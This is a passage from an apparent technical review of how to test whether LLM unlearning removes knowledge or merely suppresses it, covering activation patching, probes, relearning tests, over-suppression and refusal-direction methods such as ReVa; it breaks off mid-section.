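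Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use a method that depends less on this assumption. *Activation patching* inserts a hidden state from one model into another as it runs. They take hidden states from the unlearned model, insert them into the taught model, and measure how much less probable the right answer becomes. They then do the same with hidden states from a never-taught model. If $s$ is the taught model's normal log-probability for the answer, the share of the fact erased at layer $\ell$ is

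$$r_\ell = \frac{s - s_\ell^{\text{unlearned}}}{s - s_\ell^{\text{never-taught}}}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Suppose the never-taught model's state lowers the log-probability of "Brno" by 2 nats and the unlearned model's state lowers it by 0.4. Then $r_\ell$ is 0.2, and most of the fact is still readable at that layer. The final score averages the layers, giving more weight to those where the never-taught model's state makes a bigger difference.

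The logit lens and activation patching can give very different estimates of erasure. In one case, where a model had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer, "historical fiction", the erasure score was 0.801 with the logit lens and 0.209 with activation patching. From layer 7 to layer 13 of this 16-layer model, the logit lens indicated complete erasure, while patching never put it above 23%. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had shifted the hidden states so that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ could no longer decode the answer from them, although the taught model's later layers still could.

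Patching also shows that "I don't know" training can remove little of what a model knows. On 361 questions about TOFU's invented authors, one model trained this way averaged 0.076. It scored 0.624 on the 21 yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on every other type, such as questions about names and book titles. Other methods scored higher in the settings that best balanced forgetting against general usefulness. Gradient difference scored 0.52, NPO 0.62 and RMU 0.67, so they seem to have removed part of what the model had learned. The score can't detect over-suppression because it is capped at 1.

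### A probe for memorized text

Rupa and Andy wanted a probe that could detect whether a model had memorized a text on any subject, whereas a birthplace probe covers only one kind of fact. For Pythia-70M, they collected seven texts that are widely copied on the web, such as software licenses, and wrote a paraphrase of each. They trained the probe on six of the text-paraphrase pairs and tested it on the seventh, repeating this until they had tested it on every pair.

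Wording alone could give a paraphrase away, so they also measured how well a probe could separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorized. They subtracted this accuracy from the first:

$$g = \text{accuracy}_{\text{memorized vs paraphrase}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{paraphrase vs paraphrase}}$$

The average gap across layers was 0.323. A copy of the model with random weights, which had memorized nothing, still had a gap of 0.188, so more than half of the average gap has some cause other than memorization. The difference between the two models was much clearer in the later layers, though.

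Rupa and Andy trained a transformer with about 810,000 parameters to recall one secret sentence. They then tried to remove the sentence using gradient ascent, NPO, a simplified version of NPO, RMU and "I don't know" training. Every method except gradient ascent made the model stop producing the secret, but the probe's accuracy stayed at 1.000 after all five.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe on a model that was never taught the secret might well have scored 1.000 too. With only one secret, there is no other memorized sentence on which to test the probe, and Rupa and Andy acknowledge that a probe then reaches 1.000 by construction.

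In a proper test with nine secrets, Rupa and Andy trained the model that knew them to imitate the predictions of a second model that had never learned them. This lowered the lowest probability the first model gave to any secret from 0.98 to 0.000026, with almost no loss of general ability. The probe still scored 0.922 on the first model, compared with at most 0.661 on the second, which showed that the first had learned to behave like the second but kept hidden states that the second lacked.

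Even this result doesn't show that the secrets themselves survived, because the probe detects only whether an opening once had a memorized continuation, not what the continuation was. In Marta's case, it might show that the model still treats "Marta Zelinek was born in" as familiar, without revealing "Brno".

Results for the larger Pythia model are harder to interpret because there were so few texts. At the last layer, the probe scored 0.929 before unlearning, the same after gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know" training, and 0.857 after RMU. But when Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels and took the best score from five layers, about one shuffle in twenty also reached 0.929.

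Their own method, probe-geometry alignment, trains the model against the probe. For each layer $d$ in a chosen set $A$, it penalizes the difference between memorized text $i$ and its control along the probe's direction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{other text}} + \frac{\lambda}{N|A|}\sum_{d \in A}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\hat{w}_d \cdot \big[h_d(\text{memorized}_i) - h_d(\text{control}_i)\big]\Big)^2$$

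The first term preserves the model's ability to predict other text. The method refits $\hat{w}_d$ every few steps because the direction moves as the model changes. On Pythia, the method made each token of the memorized texts about 26 times less likely and kept 88.6% of the model's general capability, compared with about 3 times and 79.4% for "I don't know" training.

The method was less effective at removing the probe's signal. A new probe at the last layer classified every test text wrongly, which shows that the signal remained, because reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy $a$ and $1 - a$. By that measure, the probe's score rose from 0.929 to 1.000. A second version of the method reduced the score of one type of linear probe to 0.548 at a middle layer, but a nonlinear classifier still scored 0.789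 there.

Another result limits how far these findings extend. A probe trained on Pythia's naturally memorized texts scored 0.500, which is chance, at nearly every layer when tested on a secret that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. TOFU's facts are also added by fine-tuning, so they may leave different traces from facts learned in the original training.

### Relearning tests

Developers often fine-tune models for new purposes, and Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that this alone can accidentally restore erased concepts. In a *relearning test*, researchers fine-tune a model to try to restore them deliberately. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the Harry Potter model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about a tenth of the series, and its familiarity with the series rose close to the original Llama-2's. But a model fine-tuned on thousands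 of sentences about Harry Potter can also learn about him from scratch.

Deeb and Roger designed a test to avoid this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning process. The information is gone only if the weights after unlearning reveal nothing about the answer:

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

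Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about one quantity from another. If Marta had been born in Ostrava instead of Brno, the unlearned weights should be the same, apart from chance variation in training.

No one can calculate this quantity for a large model, so the test estimates it indirectly. The developer makes the model unlearn a collection of unrelated facts, which the tester splits at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$. The tester then retrains the model on $T$ and tests it on $V$. Suppose the facts are randomly chosen birth years of invented people. Learning one person's birth year doesn't help the model infer another's, so if it can again answer questions about $V$, the answers must have come from its weights, and retraining on $T$ has undone a general suppression of such facts.

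Deeb and Roger mostly used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Besides the birth years, they tested dates of historical events, general-knowledge questions and a filtered version of WMDP. Each $T$ had 628 facts and each $V$ had 157. They unlearned the facts with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, using ordinary sentences, and then retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. Their measure was

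$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

Among models that lost no more than 5% of their retain-set accuracy, the recovery rate was always at least 88%. Stronger unlearning often failed to prevent recovery too, even though it reduced retain-set accuracy much more.

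The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge remains, because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 70%, an unlearned model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 62%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge would still be in place.

A control supports this reading for the birth years. When Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned any of them, its accuracy on $V$ reached at most 31.2%.

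They also tried a harder case, hiding some people's birth years while the model continued to output others. They first trained only the lower half of the model's layers on the facts, then ran unlearning only on the upper half, so the lower layers kept the facts. Accuracy on the hidden birth years fell to 32%, and retraining raised it to 92%.

If unlearning hid each fact by a separate mechanism, retraining the model on some of the facts might not recover the others, even though they remain in the model. The test also works only with facts that can't be inferred from one another, so it is unsuitable for a broad skill such as programming.

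### When forgetting is reversible

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) use relearning to classify forgetting. They call forgetting reversible if brief retraining nearly restores the forget-set score, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins performance on the retain set. The ideal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

The experiments tested Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on scientific abstracts and computer code. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. The learning rate in the table sets the size of each training step, and the higher rate is six times the lower one.

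| Unlearning | Forget set after unlearning | Forget set after relearning | Retain set after unlearning | Retain set after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, lower learning rate | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, higher learning rate | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| NPO, higher learning rate | 37.8% | 57.0% | 37.9% | 45.6% |

Each model had processed 100 consecutive deletion requests and was then retrained on the forget-set texts. In the first row, retain-set accuracy returned to 65.0% although the retraining included none of the retain set, so gradient ascent had disabled that knowledge without removing it. At the higher learning rate, accuracy recovered on neither set, but only because unlearning had severely damaged the model. Its hidden states had moved about twelve times as far from their original values as in the first row.

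After a single request, the damage was milder, and relearning usually reversed most of it. In Xu and colleagues' main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

Xu and colleagues came closest to the ideal with a form of gradient difference that changes only the most influential parameters. In one run, it reduced forget-set accuracy to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised this to only 31.5%. But unlearning also lowered the model's retain-set score by 14 points. The retraining data included none of the forget set, and retraining on the forget set had quickly restored performance in other experiments. Xu and colleagues therefore call this forgetting only "seemingly irreversible".

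### What else could explain fast relearning

An unlearned model that quickly regains its old score may be learning the facts from scratch. When Xu and colleagues retrained one NPO model on the forget set, its accuracy reached 83.8%, five points higher than before unlearning. They suggest that unlearning had strengthened features connected with the forgotten texts. A simpler possibility is that the gain came from extra training on the texts used in the test. Giving the original model the same extra training would help distinguish these explanations.

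Retraining can also restore a model's ability to answer without restoring any particular fact. Lee and colleagues gave unlearned and never-taught models one pass of training on TOFU's forgotten facts. Judging from their published figures, ROUGE scores, which measure overlap with the reference answer, typically rose about nine times as much in the unlearned models as in the never-taught ones. Residual knowledge probably explains some of this difference. But a never-taught TOFU model already writes fluent answers that share many words with the reference, while an unlearned model may start from refusals or nonsense and so has more to gain just by returning to the usual format.

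Results also depend on the training data. In the tiny transformer that Rupa and Andy edited to suppress one secret, a single training step on the secret brought it back, but fifty steps on ordinary background text did not raise its probability above 0.0026. Someone who ran only the second test might conclude that the edit had removed the secret, although the first test suggests it was only suppressed.

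Relearning speed therefore means little without a comparison model that was never taught the material and goes through the same retraining. Most deployed models have no such counterpart. Deeb and Roger largely avoided this problem by testing only facts left out of the retraining. Retraining might still make a model more willing to answer or better at multiple-choice questions, but neither change would give it knowledge of a randomly chosen birth year.

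### How an output can vanish while its feature survives

In very small networks, researchers can see directly what unlearning changes. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to detect whether any of several clauses was true. A clause might require four particular inputs to be on at once. Each clause leaves a visible pattern in the first layer's weights, so the researchers could unlearn one clause and check whether its pattern remained.

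Gradient ascent stopped the networks from recognizing the target clause but left its pattern in the weights almost unchanged. The cosine distance between the old and new weights was at most 0.002, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means no relation.

Training on the other clauses alone restored the target within 60 passes through the data in 46% of the networks unlearned with gradient ascent and 83% of those unlearned with *task vectors*, a method that subtracts the weight changes produced by learning a concept. During this retraining, the weights moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during unlearning, which chance drift would not explain. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the clauses rely on some of the same features, so training on one can repair another.

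They also trained new encodings by distillation, in which a student network imitates a teacher using only data without the target clause. The resulting weights did not resemble the old pattern, and training on other clauses never restored the target. By contrast, the distilled model in Rupa and Andy's experiment began as the model that contained the secrets and kept much of its internal structure.

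The distilled networks also show why relearning speed can mislead. When Kodama and colleagues trained them on the target clause, the networks typically learned it in 17 passes, compared with 7 for networks unlearned by gradient ascent. A network with no trace of the clause was only slightly slower.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show another way for an output to go silent. Their network compresses 16 numbers into 4 and then reconstructs them. Two of the inputs, A and B, share one direction in the compressed state and point opposite ways along it. When only B is present, with size $m$, its output is

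$$\text{output}_B = \max(0,\ q\,m + b)$$

where $q$ measures how strongly B affects its own output and $b$ is an adjustable constant called a bias. With $q = 1$, $m = 0.6$ and $b = -0.1$, the output is 0.5. If training lowers $b$ to −0.8, the output becomes zero, although the network still computes $q\,m$ as before.

Samanta and colleagues trained 100 such networks to stop reporting B while keeping the compressed state fixed. The AUROC for detecting B from their output fell to 0.505, close to chance. Restoring only the old value of $b$ raised it to 0.815. Recovery was still partial, and at a false-alarm rate of about 1% the networks detected B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it.

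A different repair made B's output larger but reduced the AUROC to 0.159, because the network now reported B when only A was present. A recovery test therefore needs cases where the correct answer is different, since a retrained language model that outputs "Brno" for every novelist hasn't recovered Marta's birthplace.

When Samanta and colleagues let the compressed state change during unlearning, B's contribution shrank to about a hundredth of its original size. Restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear probe scored 0.511, about chance. A more flexible classifier based on decision trees still scored 0.722, so the linear probe had missed some information. Adding a little random noise to the compressed state reduced this classifier to chance too, which suggests that the remaining trace was fragile.

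These networks show that suppression can work this way, but Samanta and colleagues caution that their study "does not establish that LLM unlearning follows the same dynamics". The networks' features were independent numbers with known positions, while facts in a language model depend on one another and do not come with known positions.

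## Checking the tests on models whose contents are known

A probe or a relearning test is easier to trust once it has given the right result on a model whose contents are known. Kaleem (*Compared to What?*, 2026) built such models: some that had learned a set of facts, some that had never learned them, and some that still contained the facts but no longer stated them. Kaleem then checked which tests could distinguish hidden facts from absent ones, and applied those tests to models unlearned with NPO and RMU.

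*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) had already done part of this. They trained 30 models with TOFU's forget set and 30 without it, then checked how well 12 output-based measures separated the two groups. The AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends the check to models that handle images. But none of *OpenUnlearning*'s 60 models had learned the facts and then been trained to withhold them, the case that matters most for unlearning.

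### Three kinds of reference model

Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birthplace from a list of 12 cities, such as Vienna or Cairo. Each city's name is a single token, so a question, a probe and the logit lens all test for the same word. The forget set contains 48 of the people and the retain set contains 60. The other 48 are controls, who appear in no model's training data.

The experiments used GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters in 12 layers, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 596 million in 28. From each, Kaleem made three kinds of reference model:

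- The *taught* model learned the birthplaces of everyone in the forget and retain sets, and answered almost every question about them correctly.
- The *never-taught* models had the same training without the forget set. Kaleem trained three, with different random seeds. They named the right city for 2% to 6% of the forget set, where guessing would give about 8%.
- The *frozen-layer* models started as the taught model and went through NPO, but Kaleem let only the upper layers change. In GPT-2 the first 9 or 11 layers stayed frozen, and in Qwen3 the first 21 or 27.

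These models are known cases of suppression because their frozen layers process every input exactly as they did in the taught model. If those layers encoded a person's birthplace before unlearning, they still do, whatever the model answers.

Kaleem also had to make sure that the unlearned models had forgotten to a similar degree, because gentle unlearning leaves answers in place and harsh unlearning wrecks the model. The comparison uses the earliest version of each model that met three conditions:

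- It named the right city for at most 15% of the forget set.
- It kept at least 80% of the taught model's accuracy on the retain set.
- Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was at most 1.2 times the taught model's.

The results for real methods come from the only six models that met the conditions, five unlearned with NPO and one with RMU. Gradient difference never met them. RMU barely did, only on Qwen3 and only after Kaleem extended its training. NPO met them in two of three runs on GPT-2. NPO first failed on Qwen3, so Kaleem raised the perplexity limit to 1.35 and ran it again, although one of the three new runs would have met the original limit too.

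### Which tests detected the hidden facts

Each test gives every person in the forget set a score, such as the probability that a probe assigns to the right city. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen person scores higher in the tested model than in a never-taught one. At 0.5, the test doesn't distinguish the two models. Values near 1 mean the tested model scores consistently higher, and values near 0 mean it scores consistently lower. When Kaleem compared never-taught models with each other, most AUROCs fell between 0.44 and 0.56.

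For the frozen-layer models, the AUROCs were:

| Test | GPT-2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, wording used in training | 0.55 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Right answers, new wording | 0.56–0.58 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 |

The relearning test scored between 0.65 and 0.80 across the two models. Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forget set, tested it on the other half, and compared the gain with the gain from retraining on control people. This comparison should cancel out improvements that come only from practice with the question format.

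Kaleem had selected these models for giving few right answers, so counting right answers could hardly have told them apart. The result still matters because an evaluation that only counted right answers would have passed models known to contain the facts.

Finding the answer with the logit lens was easy, because it read layers that unlearning hadn't changed. Finding it with the last-layer probe was harder, because NPO had trained the layers just before the probe to stop producing the answer. Still, the frozen-layer models represent only one way of hiding a fact, and a probe that can find facts in unchanged layers might miss them after a method has changed the layers where they were readable.

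A rule that Kaleem used in earlier, unpublished work failed on known cases. It counted a change as specific to the forget set if the hidden states for people in that set moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the control people. The rule rejected LEACE on GPT-2, although LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could read about a chosen property. It accepted a frozen-layer version of Qwen3 in which 27 of 28 layers were unchanged. The distance a hidden state moves is evidently a poor guide to whether it has lost information.

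The taught model also helps catch ordinary mistakes. In the earlier work, the padding used to make questions equal in length shifted the positions GPT-2 assigned to words. The taught model seemed to know only 38% of the forget set, but scored 100% once Kaleem fixed the error. In an unlearned model, the same error could have looked like forgetting.

### Where probes and relearning disagree

Kaleem then applied the tests to the six models unlearned with ordinary methods. The probe column covers two layers, the last one and one about three-quarters of the way through the model.

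| Model | Linear probe | Logit lens, middle layers | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 after NPO | 0.52–0.61 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.69 |
| Qwen3 after NPO | 0.54–0.62 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.58–0.61 |
| Qwen3 after RMU | 0.50–0.54 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The tests disagree most clearly on the RMU model. A linear probe found the right city for 10% of the forget set, the same as on a never-taught model. But retraining on half of the people brought back knowledge of the others at least as readily as in the frozen-layer models. The logit lens also found a partial trace, so the linear probe was the only one of the three tests that found no remaining knowledge.

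The disagreement is less certain for NPO. Kaleem concludes that the NPO models relearn much faster than a never-taught model. But on Qwen3, their relearning AUROCs (0.58 to 0.61) are almost the same as the last-layer probe's (0.57 to 0.62), and Kaleem treats the probe's AUROCs as roughly the never-taught level. With 48 people in each model, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06.

The argument depends more on a second scale, on which the never-taught model is 0 and the taught model is 1. The Qwen3 models unlearned with NPO scored 0.01 to 0.11 on this scale with a probe and 0.70 to 0.84 with relearning. But a taught model that already answers nearly everything has little room to gain from retraining, and Kaleem acknowledges that the scale becomes unstable when its two endpoints are close. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, so it is unknown how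 much the result varies by chance. The results for all five NPO models were in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the runs on each architecture share one comparison model.

The two kinds of result can both be right. A probe measures what a model computes in response to a question, whereas relearning speed also depends on how far the model's weights are from weights that would let it answer. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, separated these two factors in an experiment with models of 100 million parameters. One model had learned English and Korean, and another only English. The researchers trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until their predictions nearly matched. They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same predictions.

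All three models now behaved almost identically. But when the researchers taught them Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one, while the copy that had started from random weights was about as slow as the English-only model. The same happened with multiplication and division. The original weights had therefore kept something that helped the model relearn, even though it behaved almost exactly like a model that had never had the knowledge.

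Image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised accuracy on forgotten images from about 50% to nearly 100%. A classifier that had never seen the forgotten images stayed at 50%. How far unlearning had moved a model's weights partly predicted how well the model would resist relearning. The weights of Kaleem's NPO and RMU models might likewise be close enough to the taught model's for brief retraining to restore the facts, even though a linear probe no longer finds a signal in the hidden states.

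Other recovery methods can fail where retraining succeeds. After gradient ascent reduced Yi-6B's accuracy on a forget set from 78.9% to zero, Xu and colleagues tried adversarial prompts, jailbreaks, hints in the prompt and lower-precision weights. None restored the knowledge, but retraining brought accuracy back to 78.2%. Some of this recovery may be new learning, since they retrained the model on the forgotten texts.

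### Answers less probable than ignorance would make them

Only one of Kaleem's tests flagged every unlearned model. It compares the log-probability of the correct city in the unlearned model with its log-probability in a model that was never taught the fact, so it needs only output probabilities.

The never-taught models averaged −9.0 nats on GPT-2 and −11.4 on Qwen3, far below the −2.5 nats each city would get if a model divided its probability evenly among the 12 cities. The never-taught models were therefore probably making confident guesses at other cities. An evaluator who assumed that an ignorant model spreads its probability evenly would have wrongly concluded that even these models were suppressing the answer.

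The unlearned models gave the right city an even lower probability than the never-taught model did. For RMU the gap was about 8 nats, which makes the city $e^{8}$, or roughly 3,000, times less likely. The smallest gap for NPO on Qwen3 was 23 nats, a factor of about ten billion. The AUROCs were between 0.10 and 0.17, so a randomly chosen person's city was usually less probable after unlearning than in the never-taught model.

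Part of this drop is general damage, which Kaleem measured with the control people. No model ever learned where they were born, so a lower probability for their assigned cities can't come from unlearning those facts. Subtracting their drop leaves the part specific to the forget set:

| Model | Drop for control people (nats) | Further drop for forget set (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, frozen-layer | 10.0–14.1 | 8.6–22.7 | 18.6–36.8 |
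| GPT-2 after NPO | 15.9–16.8 | 7.8–9.7 | 23.7–26.5 |
| Qwen3, frozen-layer | 13.4–21.4 | 38.8–44.3 | 57.7–60.8 |
| Qwen3 after NPO | 10.0–14.6 | 13.2–31.5 | 23.2–46.1 |
| Qwen3 after RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

For NPO on GPT-2, about two-thirds of the drop is general damage. For RMU, almost all of the drop is specific to the forget set, and those 6.7 nats make the right answer about 800 times less likely. The part of the drop specific to the forget set was clearly above zero for every unlearned model.

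Over-suppression matters because an improbable answer can be as informative as a probable one. Suppose someone asks an unlearned model where Marta Zelinek was born and looks at the probabilities of 12 cities. Eleven have log-probabilities between −5 and −15 nats, and "Brno" has −40. Nothing would lead a model that had never learned about Marta to single out her real birthplace, so training probably pushed "Brno" down. Anyone who can see the probabilities can therefore recover the answer by looking for the lowest one, even if the model never outputs it.

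Over-suppression also fails Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, because the weights still depend on Marta's birthplace. If she had been born in Ostrava, unlearning would have pushed down "Ostrava" instead. Pushing the answer down further makes the weights stronger evidence of where she was born.

Kaleem's figures don't quite show that the cities could be recovered in this way. They compare the right city's probability between models and between groups of people, but not with the probabilities of the other 11 cities for the same person. Unlearning might have made all 12 cities improbable after a forgotten name, which would reveal that the name was in the forget set without revealing the person's birthplace. Ranking the 12 cities for each person would show whether the birthplace can be recovered.

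Larger models show over-suppression too. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) made a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model unlearn BBC news articles, then measured how often a forgotten article scored as less familiar than one the model had never seen. For a model never taught the forgotten articles, the figure was 47%, close to the 50% expected by chance. For a model unlearned with NPO and retain-set training, it was about 97%, calculated from their published score. *FaLW* (2026) found that SalUn, another unlearning method, consistently gives the forget set lower probabilities than a retrained model does.

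The NPO model in *MUSE* had over-suppressed the wording of the forgotten articles, but it had also kept many of the facts. On questions about their content it scored 54.6, compared with 63.9 before unlearning and 33.1 for a model never trained on the articles.

### A gap in the opposite direction

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found a gap in the opposite direction, although Kaleem cites it as the same effect. Their unlearned models had a loss 2.82 nats below the never-taught level. Loss is the log-probability with its sign reversed, so the forgotten answers were about 17 times more likely than in a model that had never learned them, which is evidence of residual knowledge.

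Yang and Yeung used nine models with between 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each five times, with different seeds, on four invented facts to forget and four to keep. For each of these 45 taught models, they trained a never-taught counterpart on the same sequence of texts without the forget set. They then produced 820 unlearned versions using several methods.

Some versions looked successful by a common standard because their predictions closely matched the never-taught model's on the phrasings used in training. The 2.82-nat gap appeared when Yang and Yeung asked these versions about the same facts in new words. Unlearning had made the model respond to familiar phrasings as if it lacked the knowledge, but much of that knowledge was still available through other phrasings.

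Their experiments also produced over-suppression. Gradient ascent and NPO often pushed forgotten answers far past the never-taught level, which agrees with Kaleem's finding. Which error occurs seems to depend on the method, how strongly it is applied and how the question is worded. For reworded questions, Kaleem reports only whether the answers were right, so over-suppression in those models might not extend much beyond the original phrasings.

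A model can also match the never-taught level while keeping all its knowledge. Yang and Yeung took taught models and subtracted 10 from the scores of the tokens in the answers they were supposed to forget. In 12 of 45 cases, the resulting model passed all of their output-based tests, because the penalty happened to put the answer about where a never-taught model would. An answer at that level is therefore weak evidence of removal, although an answer far below it is good evidence of suppression. Yang and Yeung point out that relearning would immediately reveal that such a model still had the knowledge.

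They also tried a test that doesn't need a never-taught model. It compares the forget set with invented facts of the same kind that the model was never taught, and rejects the model if the forget set has changed suspiciously little. The test rejected the taught model in all 45 cases and accepted the never-taught one in 44.

On TOFU, however, it rejected every unlearned version. TOFU's never-taught model guesses well enough that its loss is only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forget set, compared with about 8 on unfamiliar questions. No reasonable amount of unlearning would make a model's loss on the forget set as high as its loss on the invented facts. The substitute works only when the retain set gives no clues to the forgotten answers.

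### How much never-taught models differ

Even with a never-taught model available, a small gap may reflect only variation between retrainings. Yang and Yeung retrained the never-taught model three times for one model in each of five families and measured how much the log-probability of each forgotten answer differed between retrainings. The 90th percentile of this difference across facts ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families, with a median of 0.93. Two models that were never taught a fact could therefore assign its answer probabilities that differ by a factor of 2.5 in the median family and 19 in the noisiest.

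A gap of one nat on a single fact could therefore be chance. The 2.82-nat gap is an average over 948 measurements, with a confidence interval from 2.48 to 3.16, so it is much more reliable than a gap of that size on one fact. Kaleem's gaps for NPO are far larger than any of these.

The order in which a model learned its data also affects unlearning. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in different orders, then had each model unlearn one dataset, a set of refusals. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of those refusals by 14.9 nats if the model had learned them first and by 2.9 nats if it had learned them last.

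They prove a related result for linear regression. Let $\Delta\theta_0$ be the difference in weights between two models that saw the same data in different orders. After $t$ steps of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ on $k$ forget-set examples, whose inputs form the matrix $X_F$, the difference is

$$\Delta\theta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}\,X_F^{\top}X_F\right)^{t}\Delta\theta_0$$

Each step multiplies the part of the difference that lies along the forget-set inputs by a factor greater than one. The two models' predictions therefore diverge exponentially, and after enough steps at most one of them can be close to any given never-taught model. The proof covers methods that use only the forget set, so it does not apply to Kaleem's method, NPO with retain-set training.

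The experiment still bears on Kaleem's results because in both Kaleem's work and TOFU, unlearning comes straight after the model has learned the facts, when Yu and colleagues found forgetting slowest. Developers of deployed models usually want to remove material that the model learned much earlier. Unlearning that material might need less force and suppress answers less, or the same settings might suppress them even more.

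Repeating the unlearning doesn't fully solve the problem of chance variation either. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, show that if a researcher trains $n$ models and runs unlearning $m$ times from each, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{m}\right)$$

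With only one taught model, $n$ is 1, and more unlearning runs cannot reduce the first term. Lanyon and colleagues used 75 training seeds for image classifiers and found that this term was often the larger one. For each architecture, Kaleem started all the repeated NPO runs from a single taught model, so their agreement shows little about what would happen with a different taught model.

Kaleem's models are also far smaller than the ones people use, and each fact is one invented city. Unlearning can act at more points in a longer answer, and suppressing the first token may be enough to prevent the rest. Facts from ordinary training are harder to isolate than an invented birthplace, because they may appear in many training texts and be connected with other things the model has learned.

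## Training a model to lose a fact and say so

Training a model only to say "I don't know" mostly teaches it to use those words, even after RMU has scrambled its hidden states. DF-MCQ and training towards "unknown" features are meant to change what the model represents. Other methods go further and train the model both to lose the fact and to say that it doesn't know it. These methods can be used to test whether training can make a model's stated ignorance match its internal state.

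### Moving hidden states towards refusal

ReVa, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, starts from a model already unlearned with RMU. It then replaces RMU's random target with a direction taken from the model's own refusals:

1. Ask the RMU model 20 questions it can't answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois. A system prompt tells the model to admit uncertainty.
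2. Record the hidden state just before each reply and average the 20 results to get a vector $\mathbf{r}$ for each layer.
3. Train the model on forget-set texts so that their hidden states at a chosen layer move towards $\mathbf{r}$.

The loss for the last step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ReVa}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|M_\theta(t;x) - c\,\mathbf{r}\big\|^2\right]$$

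where $L(x)$ is the number of tokens in the text and $c$ sets the scale. A second term protects the retain set. The training data contain no refusals, so the model has no set phrase to memorize.

The ReVa model refused 60.86% of open questions in the first turn and 45.42% in both turns, so it maintained about 75% of its refusals after the follow-up question, compared with 41% after "I don't know" training. It answered as many general-knowledge questions correctly as the original Zephyr model. But when Gu and colleagues kept asking paraphrased follow-up questions, the refusal rate fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth. They did not run this longer test on other models.

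Whatever ReVa taught the model about its own ignorance hardly carried over to multiple-choice questions. With four options, the model scored 30.56%, where guessing would give 25%, which suggests that it knew fewer than one answer in ten. When "I don't know" was available as a fifth option, the model chose it on only 7.18% of questions according to the main results, and on 3.18% according to a comparison of layers that seems to cover the same model. The original model chose it on 3.30%.

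It is also unclear what $\mathbf{r}$ represents. The average includes everything the 20 prompts have in common, including the instruction to admit uncertainty. LUNAR, an earlier method from *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), subtracts the forget set's average state from the average state for prompts the model already declines. According to *TULIP* (2026), those prompts can be harmful requests or questions about fictitious entities. A state copied from harmful requests would represent unwillingness more than ignorance. *ASRU* (2026) comes closer to real unfamiliarity by taking its direction from images the model has never seen.

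When Gu and colleagues skipped RMU and applied ReVa directly, the model refused only 2.43% of questions and its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. ReVa therefore relies on RMU to remove the knowledge. But Deeb and Roger, and separately Kaleem, found that brief retraining brought back much of what RMU had hidden. Gu and colleagues did not run a relearning test, so the ReVa model may be claiming not to know facts that its weights still contain.

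### Separate objectives for knowledge and refusal

Chen, Wen and colleagues take a different approach in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*. Their method, Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), trains models that answer questions about images. They say that a model has reached "honest ignorance" if it meets three conditions:

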